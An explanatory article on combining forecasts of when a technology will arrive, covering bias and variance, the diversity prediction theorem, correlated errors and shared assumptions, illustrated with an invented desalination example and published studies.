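# Combining technology forecasts whose methods share assumptions or leave out rival approaches

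## What it means to combine forecasts of a technology's arrival

A technology forecast predicts when someone will invent a useful machine, material, technique or process, how well it will perform, or how fast it will spread. This is roughly the definition in the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a chapter-length survey of the field. Forecasts of arrival deal with the timing. Governments and firms want them to help decide what to fund and what to prepare for, and they often have several that disagree.

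Combining means making one forecast out of several by a stated rule, in the hope that their errors partly cancel. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, requires a rule that others could replicate, such as a simple average. A committee that agrees on a middle date through discussion does not meet that standard. Armstrong cites a 1987 survey in which about two thirds of 134 American companies reported combining their sales forecasts at least sometimes, and he suspects that most of them meant informal combining.

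### Dates, distributions and errors

Suppose that several teams are trying to forecast when a plant will first turn seawater into drinking water for ten cents a cubic metre. (The target and all the numbers that go with it are invented.)

One team gives a point forecast, a single date of 2040. Another gives a probability distribution over arrival dates: a 10% chance that the plant exists by 2032, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2065, and the last 10% for later or never. The median of this distribution, the date at which the probability reaches 50%, matches the first team's forecast. A third team might have the same median but put nearly all its probability between 2038 and 2042, and a city deciding whether to build a reservoir should treat those two distributions very differently. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, that most studies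 of combining deal with point forecasts, even though a point forecast alone is not enough to base a decision on.

The error of a point forecast is the forecast date minus the actual date. If the plant opens in 2046, a forecast of 2040 has an error of −6 years, meaning it was six years early. A distribution has no single error of this kind, but given enough forecasts, one can check whether they are calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 10% happen about one time in ten.

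Bias and variance describe the errors of a forecast method over many uses. Take a method with a record on four earlier technologies, where its errors were −9, −5, −7 and −3 years. The bias is the average error, −6 years, so the method tends to run early. The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that average: (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5, which corresponds to a typical scatter of a little over two years. The two add up to the usual measure of overall accuracy, the mean squared error:

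mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here the squared bias plus the variance is 36 + 5 = 41, the same as the average of the four squared errors. A second method with errors of −12, +12, −4 and +4 years has no bias, but its variance and mean squared error are both 80. The biased method was therefore more accurate by this measure. Anyone who knew about its bias could add six years to each forecast, which would reduce its mean squared error to 5.

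Bias is hard to estimate, and harder for arrival dates than for most things people forecast. An economist who forecasts unemployment every month can measure dozens of errors, but a technology arrives only once. A forecast of when cheap desalination plants will arrive yields one error, known only when the forecast no longer matters, and one error is not enough to distinguish bias from bad luck. Any estimate of bias has to come from the method's record on other technologies, which may not resemble this one, or from a close look at the method's assumptions.

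### Methods of forecasting and approaches to building

The National Academies sort the methods for producing such a date into four types. Judgmental methods rely on expert opinion. The best known is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. This repeats for several rounds, and the median is taken as the group's response. Extrapolation extends a historical trend, and works as long as the forces behind the trend stay in place. Causal models try to describe those forces in equations and use the equations to predict the future. Scenarios are detailed stories about alternative futures, and may not produce a date.

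All of these are forecast methods, as distinct from approaches, which are ways of building the technology itself. To make cheap water, for example, an engineer might push seawater through better membranes, evaporate it with waste heat, or freeze it and melt the ice, which is nearly free of salt. The forecasting literature does not use the two terms consistently (Armstrong himself writes of "alternative approaches" where he means ways of forecasting). This does some harm, because a forecast can combine many methods but consider few approaches, or the reverse.

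The table gives median dates for the ten-cent plant. A dash means that nobody made the forecast.

| Forecast method | Membranes | Evaporation | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating past costs | 2041 | – | – |
| Engineering cost model | 2038 | – | – |
| Survey of engineers | 2044 | 2052 | 2036 |

In the first column, three quite different methods agree to within six years, and their average is 2041. This may well be a solid forecast for membranes. But if a freezing plant reaches ten cents in 2035, the combined forecast of cheap water is six years late, even if all three methods were right about membranes.

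The bottom row, in contrast, applies one method, the survey of engineers, to three approaches, so it at least includes freezing. But if engineers as a profession are too hopeful about new plants, all three dates are likely to be too early, and there is no second method to reveal the bias. Averaging the three dates, which gives 2044, would not help either, because cheap water arrives when the first approach succeeds, regardless of what happens to the others afterwards.

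Readers can learn little about a combination from the number of forecasts in it. Five forecasts could come from applying five methods to one approach or from applying the same method to five approaches, and these two sets would fail in different circumstances.

### Forecasts of the same thing

The average along the bottom row goes wrong because its three dates are answers to three different questions. The modern study of combining forecasts started from *The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and the econometrician Clive Granger (reprinted in Granger 2001). Its first sentence restricts the subject to two or more forecasts "of the same event". That restriction is easy to meet for airline passengers, the paper's test case, because everyone is forecasting the same monthly count, but meeting it takes work when the event is the arrival of a technology.

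Before combining forecasts, an analyst has to define the event being forecast. "Arrival" can mean a laboratory demonstration, a first commercial plant or a tenth of the market, and decades may separate them. If one team expects a pilot plant in 2032 and another expects widespread use in 2048, the two forecasts are compatible, and their average, 2040, predicts neither event. The National Academies make framing the question the first step of any forecast, and one of their examples shows why the wording matters. In a long-range Delphi study of 1964, RAND asked its participants for breakthroughs that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. A technology may become feasible well before somebody has paid for it and built it.

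Conditions are easier to miss. Suppose that one team gives an 80% chance of the ten-cent plant by 2040 if governments double their research funding, and 40% if they do not, while a second team gives a single figure for the world as it is likely to go. The first team's 80% cannot go into an average with the second team's figure. It needs converting first, with a probability for the condition. If the doubling has a 25% chance, the first team's overall probability is

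0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50

and 50% is the number to combine. A similar trap lies in forecasts that take eventual success for granted. A panel may give a median of 2045 on the assumption that the plant arrives this century, and only a 70% chance that it arrives this century at all. Its probability of arrival by 2045 is then half of 70%, or 35%, and its unconditional median lies later than 2045. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability differ in both respects, in what they count as the event and in what they take for granted.

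Forecasts based on different data can be averaged as long as they predict the same quantity, not just quantities with the same name. Armstrong gives the example of forecasting how many cars the United States will import from Japan. One can extrapolate the number of arrivals counted by American officials or the number of exports reported by Japan. The two series are likely to differ because of import duties, export subsidies and different definitions of a car's country of origin. Armstrong sees this as a reason to use both. Each series is a flawed record of the same flow of cars, and the flaws may offset each other. He also describes a 1980 study of how offshore nuclear plants would affect visits to nearby beaches. It drew on an expert survey, the experience of beaches near nuclear plants on land, and interviews with local residents about their own plans. All three sources bear on the same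 quantity, the number of visits.

### From airline passengers to a research field

People averaged estimates long before anyone had a theory of it. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), the first large review of the subject, goes back to Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two statistical estimates but judged it unusable because it required knowing how the errors were distributed. Wang and colleagues begin with Francis Galton, who found at an ox-weighing competition in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's true weight.

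Researchers began combining forecasts almost by accident. Granger (2001), in *Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later*, recalls a 1963 paper by Barnard that compared two ways of predicting a series, the then new Box–Jenkins models and an older technique that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The Box–Jenkins models were more accurate, but somebody then noticed that the simple average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either. A weighted average might do better still, so Bates and Granger set out to find the weights, using each forecast's past errors on the airline data. The combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either of the originals.

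Bates and Granger criticized how most statisticians and businessmen behaved when they had two forecasts, which was to try to find the better one and discard the other. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information, either because it uses variables that the other omits or because it assumes a different relationship between the same variables. They cautioned that in the second case a combination does not necessarily beat the better of the two forecasts. This caution applies to technology forecasting, where two teams will often fit different curves to the same few data points.

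Some statisticians objected to combining forecasts. Clemen recounts that statisticians of the time saw their job as identifying the process that generates the data, modelling it and forecasting from the model. Combining forecasts meant admitting that they could not identify the process. When Newbold and Granger presented further results in 1974, several discussants replied that if adding a second forecast improves a model, the model was wrong to begin with. Their objection had some logical merit, but the evidence went against it as practical advice. By 1989 Clemen could list more than 200 publications and call the results "virtually unanimous" in favour of combining, often with a simple average. By 2021, according to Wang and colleagues' count, nearly 14% of published forecasting papers dealt with combinations, and much of the newer work combined whole probability distributions.

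Much of the evidence for combining forecasts comes from series that repeat, such as passenger numbers, economic growth, company earnings and the weather. Forecasters in these fields learn within months how wrong they were and can adjust their weights. Someone with three forecasts of a plant that does not exist yet gets no such feedback, and so uses the same techniques without most of the data that justified them.

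### Combination and model averaging

Wang and colleagues distinguish forecast combination from model averaging by purpose, though writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Model averaging is a general way of handling doubt about which statistical model is right. For example, an analyst who cannot tell whether electricity prices, plant size or both belong in an equation for the cost of water fits all the versions and weights them. The analyst may want only a better estimate of the effect of plant size, not a forecast. Forecast combination begins with finished forecasts from any source. One might be the output of a model-averaging exercise and another an engineer's hunch.

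The difference matters most in Bayesian model averaging, where each model's weight is the probability that it is the true one. Those probabilities add up to one across the listed models, so any unlisted model is assigned zero probability. Combining forecasts doesn't require assuming that any of them is true, but the result still depends only on the forecasts included.

The arithmetic is the same in both. The result is a weighted sum of the candidates,

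combined forecast = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is a forecast and each w its weight. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, examine the restrictions that researchers place on the weights. The most familiar is that they add up to one. With calendar dates the need for it is plain: three forecasts of 2040 under weights that add up to 0.9 produce the year 1836. When the weights do add up to one, the error of the combination is the weighted average of the individual errors. As Zou and colleagues point out, the combination is then unbiased if every forecast in it is unbiased.

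The result depends heavily on that "if". Granger states the same assumption about the weights in the 1969 paper. If every forecast of the desalination plant has a bias of −6 years, so does any combination whose weights add up to one. Ideally, forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the truth, but Wang and colleagues observe that this rarely happens, because forecasters usually work from overlapping information with similar techniques. The cost trend, the engineering model and the surveyed engineers might all depend on the same official projection of cheap electricity. If power stays expensive, all three dates will be too early, and their agreement will make them look more reliable than they are. The first problem with combining forecasts of a technology's arrival is therefore that it cannot remove a mistake that all the methods make.

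The second problem can arise even when every forecast is sound on its own terms. The National Academies recommend asking what might make a current technology obsolete, the way electric motors replaced factory steam engines and steamships replaced commercial sailing ships. A forecaster who never asks this will have no estimate for the rival technology, and a weighted sum gives no weight to an approach that none of the forecasts considered. In the first column of the table, changing the weights can move the combined date anywhere between 2038 and 2044. A fourth study of membranes would add another date to the average, but the average would still leave out freezing.

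## Why averaging different methods reduces error

Averaging forecasts helps when they concern the same quantity, and a few lines of algebra show why and by how much.

Call the true value θ, the forecasts f₁ to fₙ, and their equal-weight average c. The error of any one forecast is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

fᵢ − θ = (fᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Square both sides and take the average over all n forecasts. This gives the squares of the two parts and a cross term, which is 2(c − θ) times the average of the distances fᵢ − c. The cross term is zero, because the distances of a set of numbers from their own average always cancel. If diversity means the average squared distance of the forecasts from c, the result is

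squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Averaging therefore reduces squared error, compared with the average for the individual forecasts, by exactly the diversity of the forecasts. This also holds for unequal weights, provided they add up to one and every average in the formula uses them.

Here are two sets of three forecasts, with a true value of 0:

| Forecasts | Their average | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
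|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 7 | 1.56 | 5.44 |
| −5, 1, 4 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The forecasts in the bottom row have twice the average squared error of those in the top row, but averaging them gives exactly the right value. The top-row forecasts are similar and all err in the same direction, so averaging them removes less than a quarter of their squared error.

The formula comes from machine learning, where Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) used it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* to study groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged. They called diversity "ambiguity" and pointed out that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. The social scientist Scott Page later popularized the formula as the Diversity Prediction Theorem, in the form "Crowd Error = Average Error − Diversity". It applies equally to forecasts from networks,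 economists and engineering models, because its derivation does not depend on where the forecasts come from.

The formula compares the average with a forecast picked at random from the set, not with the best one. In the top row, the forecast of 1 has a squared error of 1, far below the average's 5.44, and anyone who knew in advance that it was the best should have used it alone. For a similar reason, the LessWrong forum post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects to treating the formula as an argument for giving up one's own estimate in favour of the crowd's. Averaging is a good policy for someone who cannot tell which forecast is best.

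Diversity is the only one of the three terms that an analyst can calculate before the event, since θ does not appear in it. Because a squared error cannot be negative, the average squared error must be at least as large as the diversity, as Krogh and Vedelsby noted. The three membrane forecasts for the ten-cent desalination plant, 2038, 2041 and 2044, have a diversity of (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. Whatever year the plant opens, their average squared error will therefore be at least 6, equivalent to a typical error of about two and a half years. Diversity sets no upper limit on the error. If the plant opens in 2060, the average squared error will be 367, and averaging will still remove only 6. Krogh and Vedelsby gave the equivalent warning about networks, which must have a large average error on an input if they disagree widely about it, but may also have one when they agree closely.

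### Forecasts on both sides of the truth

Squared error is convenient for algebra, but a city waiting for cheap water may care only how many years off the forecast was. By that measure, combining the forecasts in the top row of the table brings no gain. They miss by 1, 2 and 4 years, an average of 2.33, and their combination also misses by 2.33. In the bottom row, the forecasts miss by an average of 3.33 years, but their combination has no error.

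Averaging two forecasts cancels some of their error only when one is too early and the other too late, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. Suppose one team forecasts that a plant will open in 2040 and another forecasts 2050. If it opens in 2046, the forecasts miss by six and four years, an average of five, while the combined forecast of 2045 misses by one. If it opens in 2058, they miss by eighteen and eight years, an average of thirteen, and the combined forecast also misses by thirteen.

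Averaging reduces squared error relative to the typical forecast even when the forecasts don't bracket the truth, because squaring penalizes large misses disproportionately. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), an essay on a philosophy blog, explains that the average beats a randomly chosen forecast in expectation under any strictly convex measure of error, roughly one in which each further year of error adds a larger penalty than the year before. The rule that the gain exactly equals the forecasts' diversity is specific to squared error. Absolute error in years is the borderline case, because every year counts the same. Under that measure, averaging can't do worse than the typical forecast, but it does better only if the forecasts bracket the truth.

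The experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* showed that people often underrate averaging. Many believe the average of two judges' estimates is only as accurate as the average judge. For absolute errors, that is true when both estimates are too high or both are too low, but if one is too high and the other too low, their average has a smaller error than the average judge.

Nobody can know whether two forecasts bracket the truth until the outcome is known. Someone who forecasts airline passenger numbers every month can count how often two methods bracketed the actual number over the past five years and expect a similar rate next year. But the forecasts of 2040 and 2050 bracket the truth only if the plant opens between those dates, and anyone who could estimate the chance of that would already have a forecast of the opening date. Beforehand, an analyst can at most choose forecasts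 that would be wrong for different reasons, which makes their errors more likely to differ in sign.

### How large the gain has been

The absolute or squared error of an averaged forecast cannot exceed the average error of its components, so studies keep finding, as expected, that averaging helps. Their useful findings are how much it helps and what makes the gain larger.

Armstrong collected 30 comparisons between equal-weight combinations of forecasts and the average accuracy of their components, all tested on data that researchers had not used to build their methods. Combining reduced error by 12.5% on average, ranging from about 3% to 24%. When a study offered several comparisons, he used the one closest to good practice, such as a combination of four forecasts rather than two, so his average applies to combinations made with some care.

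*Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts* (Batchelor and Dua, 1995) is the best-known test of whether it helps to combine forecasters who think differently. It studied 22 economists who contributed to Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that collects forecasts of the American economy. They predicted real output, inflation, corporate profits and unemployment 6, 12 and 18 months ahead. They also reported which school of economics they followed (43% were Keynesian, 20% monetarist and 12% supply-side) and which technique they relied on (48% judgment, 28% econometric models and 24% time-series analysis), so Batchelor and Dua could compare combinations of like-minded economists with mixed ones.

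According to Armstrong's account of the results, combining the forecasts of any two economists cut the mean squared error by 9.2% on average, and combining those of ten cut it by 16.4%. The reduction was larger when the economists held different theories. Using different techniques also helped, but less, perhaps because many of the economists used more than one. Combining two technology forecasting teams that use the same software but hold opposite views of what drives progress may therefore reduce error more than combining two that use different software but share a view. Batchelor and Dua also stressed that the gain varies a good deal around its expected value, so they measured the benefit as the probability that combining reduces the error variance.

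Lobo and Nair made the same comparison in a 1990 study, which Armstrong also describes, using quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms. They had two sets of forecasts from professional analysts and two from extrapolation. Combining the two sets from analysts reduced the average percentage error by 0.6%, combining the two extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and combining one of each reduced it by 5.2%.

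Mixing types of method does not seem more effective when one compares different studies. In Armstrong's table, error fell by an average of 13.0% in the 19 comparisons that stay within one type (only experts, say, or only extrapolations) and by 11.5% in the 11 that mix types. Armstrong acknowledges this and attributes it to other differences between the studies, such as the subject, the horizon and the number of forecasts. That explanation is fair, and tests within a single study deserve more trust, but it leaves the case for mixing methods resting on a few studies of business and economic data.

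Armstrong calculated how much a second type of method adds once an analyst has already combined forecasts within the first, using one-year-ahead forecasts of American investment in plant and equipment. Combining three surveys of companies' spending plans cut their mean absolute error by 20%, and combining two econometric models cut theirs by 21%. He then averaged the combined survey forecast with the combined model forecast for 1974 to 1980, and the error fell by a further 11.5%. Seven years is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if surveys and models tend to err for different reasons.

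Armstrong recommends using at least five methods when they are cheap to obtain. Much of the evidence for that number comes from studies that combined forecasts of the same kind. Makridakis and Winkler averaged increasing numbers of extrapolations of 617 monthly series. At 18 months ahead, averaging two extrapolations reduced the error by 10.1% and averaging five reduced it by 24.2%, but further gains were small. Ashton and Ashton found much the same when they combined experts' forecasts of the number of advertising pages in *Time* magazine. These results show how quickly similar forecasts stop adding new information. Methods that differ in substance might keep adding information beyond the fifth, but few technology forecasters have five such methods.

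Simple averages also perform well in open competition. In the M4 competition, entrants forecast a large collection of business, economic and other series whose latest values the organizers had withheld. Wang and colleagues report in their review that, against far more elaborate methods, an equal-weight combination ranked third on the yearly series and the median of four simple models ranked sixth for point forecasts.

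### When diversity brings more error

The formula subtracts diversity, which seems to imply that forecasters should seek it out. Page wrote in a preface that "collective ability equals individual ability plus diversity" and called this a mathematical truth. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) quotes that preface and argues that ability is essential to Page's results and diversity is secondary.

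Changing the diversity of a set of forecasts usually changes their average error too. In the earlier example of forecasts 1, 2 and 4, replacing the 4 with 10 raises diversity from 1.56 to 16.22, but it also raises the average squared error from 7 to 35 and the squared error of the combination from 5.44 to 18.78. Replacing the 4 with −3 instead raises diversity only to 4.67, yet it reduces the combined error to zero.

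Adding a forecast can also have odd effects. If the original three numbers are forecasts that are one, two and four years late, their average is 2.33 years late. Adding a forecast that is three years late worsens the average to 2.5 years late, even though the new forecast is more accurate than one of the original three. Adding one that is sixteen years early instead improves the average slightly, to 2.25 years early. If that forecast were sixteen years late, the average would be 5.75 years late, and nobody can know the direction of the error in advance.

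In the formula itself, too, ability limits the combined error more than diversity does. If the average squared error falls to zero, the diversity and the combined error must also fall to zero. Very high diversity guarantees a high average error but is compatible with any combined error. Diversity and average error rose together in another study that Armstrong reports, in which Lobo sorted 6,560 earnings forecasts by how far the analysts disagreed. Combining lowered the average percentage error from 66.0% to 57.6% (8.4 points) in the third with the most disagreement, and from 14.7% to 12.6% (2.1 points) in the third with the least. The gain in points was four times as large where the analysts disagreed most, but the combined forecast's error there was still more than four times as large, and the two gains were about the same as a proportion of the original error.

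Deliberately making methods differ runs into the same difficulty. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a simple curve from 200 examples, holding back a different part of the examples from each network to make them differ. Each network therefore had fewer examples to learn from and made larger errors on its own. Krogh and Vedelsby had hoped that the extra disagreement would more than make up for this. Holding back 40 examples from each network did not change the error of the average, and in other set-ups the error rose or fell with no clear pattern.

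In *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, Wang, Kang and Li (2022) ran the largest test of the trade-off on these data sets. They took 103,826 series from three forecasting competitions, including M4, and applied a pool of forecasting methods to each. They then used an algorithm to select methods for each series, based on their performance on held-back data, and averaged the selected forecasts with equal weights. One pool held up to 15 variants of exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight. The other held nine techniques from different families, from repeating the last value to a neural network. The table gives the average error on later data, scaled so that 1 is the average past error of repeating the value from the previous period or the same season a cycle earlier.

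| Forecasts in the average | Variants of one technique | Nine different techniques |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.570 | 1.650 |
| Selected for accuracy | 1.519 | 1.516 |
| Selected for diversity | 1.749 | 2.244 |
| Selected for accuracy, diversity and steadiness | 1.518 | 1.516 |

Selecting methods for diversity alone was worse than not selecting at all, by more than a third in the mixed pool of nine techniques. The rule kept the methods that disagreed most, and those were often the bad ones. Even without selection, averaging the mixed pool gave a larger error than averaging variants of one technique. The mixed pool matched the single-technique pool only after the computer removed the poor performers, which suggests that using different methods is not enough on its own.

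Selecting for accuracy alone did almost as well as selecting for all three qualities. Where the two rules kept different methods, the rule that included diversity gave the better forecast for only about half of the series. The difference in average rank was statistically significant, but small. Wang, Kang and Li suggest selecting for accuracy alone when the ratio of diversity to average squared error is below 0.2, and considering diversity too when it is above 0.5. By the formula, this ratio is also the share of the squared error that averaging removes. For the middle half of their series it was between 0.23 and 0.53, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 12% to 31% in the typical error. Armstrong's 12.5% would be at the lower end of that range.

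Disagreement among forecasts can help determine how to weight them in a combination, if there are enough past series to learn how to interpret it. Wang, Kang and Li describe a method, by Kang and other colleagues, that sets the weights using only measures of how the forecasts disagree. It outperformed the method that came second in the M4 forecasting competition.

In *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) used a simulation to study where useful diversity comes from. The forecasters predict whether an outcome will be good or bad. The outcome depends on many attributes, each forecaster looks at only a few of them, and the group decides by majority vote. One reward scheme gives a forecaster a fixed amount for being right, while the other gives more when fewer of the others are right, as in betting. Forecasters either learn alone or may copy those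 who earn more.

The most accurate groups had betting-style rewards and no copying, but their individual members were the least accurate. A fixed reward and copying both draw forecasters towards the same few informative attributes, which makes each forecaster more accurate but the group less accurate. Accepting less accurate individuals improves the group here because the attributes they study affect the outcome, so each forecaster has relevant information that the others lack. The forecaster who was sixteen years early in the earlier example may not have any such information. The simulated forecasters also have the advantage of testing each attribute against up to 300 past periods before deciding to keep it.

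### From monthly series to a single date

Almost all of this evidence comes from repeated, short-range forecasts. Half of Armstrong's 30 comparisons use forecasts for a single period ahead, such as a day, a quarter or a year. The longest horizon that his table states is six years, for camera sales in 17 countries, where Armstrong predicted earlier sales from later ones and combining reduced the error by 4.2%. Batchelor and Dua's economists forecast at most 18 months ahead. The competition data of Wang, Kang and Li include yearly series with forecasts up to six years ahead, but every series has a record of past values.

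Armstrong reports two studies about technology. Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick (1950) asked 26 judges to predict social and technological events, which produced over 3,000 forecasts. The average judge was wrong 47% of the time, and the combined forecasts were wrong 34% of the time. Armstrong's table lists this reduction as 13, in percentage points. Relative to the original error it is 28%, one of the largest gains in the review. Meade and Islam (1998) applied seven extrapolation methods to 47 sets of technology data, and the combined forecast was more accurate than the method that had best fitted the past data in 77% of cases. Both results are encouraging, but neither establishes that combining improves forecasts of arrival dates. The judges were predicting whether events would happen, and errors have more chances to cancel when there are more events. Extrapolation needs a historical series,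 so the second study covers only technologies that people could already measure.

Combining forecasts may reduce error more at long range. When Makridakis and Winkler combined two extrapolations, the error fell by 4.1% at nine months ahead and by 10.1% at eighteen months. Armstrong argues that combining should help most where uncertainty is greatest, but he concedes that too few studies look beyond one period to show how the gain depends on the horizon. Forecasters warn against extrapolating so far beyond the data, so the trend between nine and eighteen months is a poor basis for estimating the gain at twenty years.

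The formula applies to a single date because it is exact for every individual event. Whenever the desalination plant arrives, the average of the forecasts will miss by no more years than the forecasts miss by on average. That is a good reason to average when no forecast is clearly the best. The 12.5% figure does not apply to a single date, because it is an average over many events, and the forecasts bracketed the truth in only some of them. If every forecast for the plant is too early, their average will miss by exactly as many years as they miss by on average.

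Choosing which methods to average is also harder for technology forecasts. In the competition data, most of the gain came from selecting methods for accuracy, which required a series of known values to test each method against. No such series exists for an arrival date. The spread of the forecasts is easy to calculate, but selecting on spread alone gave the worst results in the experiment. A technology forecaster therefore has to justify each method separately before counting its disagreement with the others as a benefit.

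Suppose someone adds to the three membrane forecasts a date of 2090 from a science-fiction novel. The diversity rises from 6 to 455, and the average moves from 2041 to 2053. The new average will be closer to the truth if the plant opens after about 2047, and further from it if the plant opens earlier. The novel contains no evidence about which will happen.

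## How shared assumptions limit what averaging can do

How much error an analyst should expect to remain after averaging depends on how far the methods' errors move together.

### The variance that remains

Suppose that n methods forecast the same date. None of them is biased, the errors of each have variance s², and any two of them have error correlation r. The error of the equal-weight average is the sum of the n errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n². Multiplying out the square of the sum gives n squared errors, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different methods' errors, each worth r·s². Therefore

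variance of the average = (n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the variance is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If they are identical, r is 1 and the variance stays at s². When r is between 0 and 1, extra methods shrink only the term (1 − r)/n, so the variance never falls below r·s².

When r is positive, each method's error behaves like the sum of a part shared by all the methods, with variance r·s², and a part specific to that method, with variance (1 − r)s². For the ten-cent desalination plant, a mistake in the common electricity projection belongs to the shared part, while a misplaced decimal in one team's spreadsheet belongs to that team's specific part. Averaging n methods divides the variance of the specific parts by n but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged.

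The same formula shows how many independent methods would do as well. An average of m independent methods has variance s²/m, and setting this equal to the variance above gives

effective number of methods = m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If the sources' errors have a positive correlation r, that smaller number can never exceed 1/r.

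If five methods have errors with a standard deviation of 10 years and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the variance of their average is 100 × (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 68, so its standard deviation is 8.2 years. If the errors were independent, it would be 4.5 years. The effective number of independent methods is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with the same standard deviation for each method.

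| Error correlation | 2 methods | 5 methods | 20 methods | Unlimited methods | Highest effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 years | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.1 |

Averaging two unrelated methods is more accurate than averaging any number of methods with a correlation of 0.6. Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on each other. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains Clemen and Winkler's result geometrically and describes how much a correlated extra expert adds as "usually very little".

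In practice, some pairs of methods are more correlated than others. If the methods are about equally accurate, the formula still holds with the average correlation over all pairs. If some are much more accurate than others, an equal-weight average may not be the best combination, and choosing the weights is a separate problem.

*Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper on aggregating expert opinion, deals with dependence that comes from shared information. Suppose five teams each estimate the cost of membranes from the records of ten plants, six of which are the same for every team. If all plants are equally informative, the correlation between the teams' errors is the shared fraction, 0.6. The teams have studied 26 plants in total, but the average of their estimates is only as precise as one estimate from about 15, because it gives each shared plant five times the weight of each unshared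 plant. An analyst who could get the records would do better to pool all 26 and make one estimate.

Overlap also makes forecasts look more certain than they are. A common textbook estimate of the uncertainty of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by √n. In the example with five methods, the common part of the error moves all five dates together, so it doesn't affect their spread. The observed standard deviation will therefore be around √40, or 6.3 years, and dividing by √5 gives an apparent uncertainty of 2.8 years, compared with a true uncertainty of 8.2 years.

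### A bias common to all the methods

If each method also has a bias b, averaging leaves it whole, and the mean squared error of the average is

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With a bias of −6 years, one method from the example has a mean squared error of 36 + 100 = 136, equivalent to a typical error of 11.7 years. Averaging five methods reduces the mean squared error to 36 + 68 = 104, equivalent to a typical error of 10.2 years. Even averaging an unlimited number of methods with otherwise unrelated errors would leave the six-year bias.

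Bias and correlated error have the same effect on a single forecast, such as the one for the plant the city is waiting for, and differ only over many forecasts. Anyone who knows the size of a bias can subtract it. But if the electricity projection is too low as often as it is too high, the methods that use it have correlated errors and no bias to subtract.

The political scientist William Ascher described one way a whole field can come to share an error. In his 1978 book *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners*, he compared American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what had happened. He concluded that a forecast's accuracy depended more on its core assumptions than on the sophistication of its method. Forecasters also tended to keep a core assumption after newer data had contradicted it, which he called "assumption drag". In the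 1940s, for example, American demographers kept projecting the low birth rates of the Depression after the baby boom had begun. A more elaborate population model that assumed the same birth rates would have produced much the same error.

If Ascher was right, an analyst who finds an outdated premise in several forecasts should first try to replace it and run the forecasts again. Adding another method that uses the same premise would help much less.

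### How much forecasts of economies, epidemics and climate overlap

Economists can measure the effect of assumptions directly, because some institutions publish their assumptions along with their forecasts. In *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected 1,390 forecasts of German economic growth for 1992 to 2018 from 12 institutions, including the Bundesbank and the International Monetary Fund. To forecast German growth, an institution must make assumptions about the rest of the world, such as the oil price, the dollar exchange rate and the growth of world trade. Institutions often use a simple rule, such as holding the exchange rate at its current level or taking oil prices from the futures market, and those that follow the same rule at the same time make the same mistake.

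About 620 of the forecasts came with assumptions about world trade, the oil price and the exchange rate. In these, the squared errors in the assumptions accounted for just over 75% of the variation in the squared errors of the growth forecasts. World trade mattered most. Across all the available data, errors in the trade assumption had a correlation of 0.78 with errors in forecast growth, compared with 0.38 for the oil price and 0.03 for the exchange rate.

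Engelke and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which institution made the forecast. Differences between institutions explained almost nothing more, while differences between years explained a further ten percentage points. So even the errors that the three assumptions did not account for depended much more on the year than on the institution. One would expect this if the institutions share other premises too, or if the same unexpected events affected all their forecasts.

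They then estimated that, with perfect assumptions, the forecasts' root mean squared error would have fallen from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points. That would have cut squared error by about 45%, well below 75%. The two figures come from different versions of the regression, and the second version attributes part of the trade effect to the particular year.

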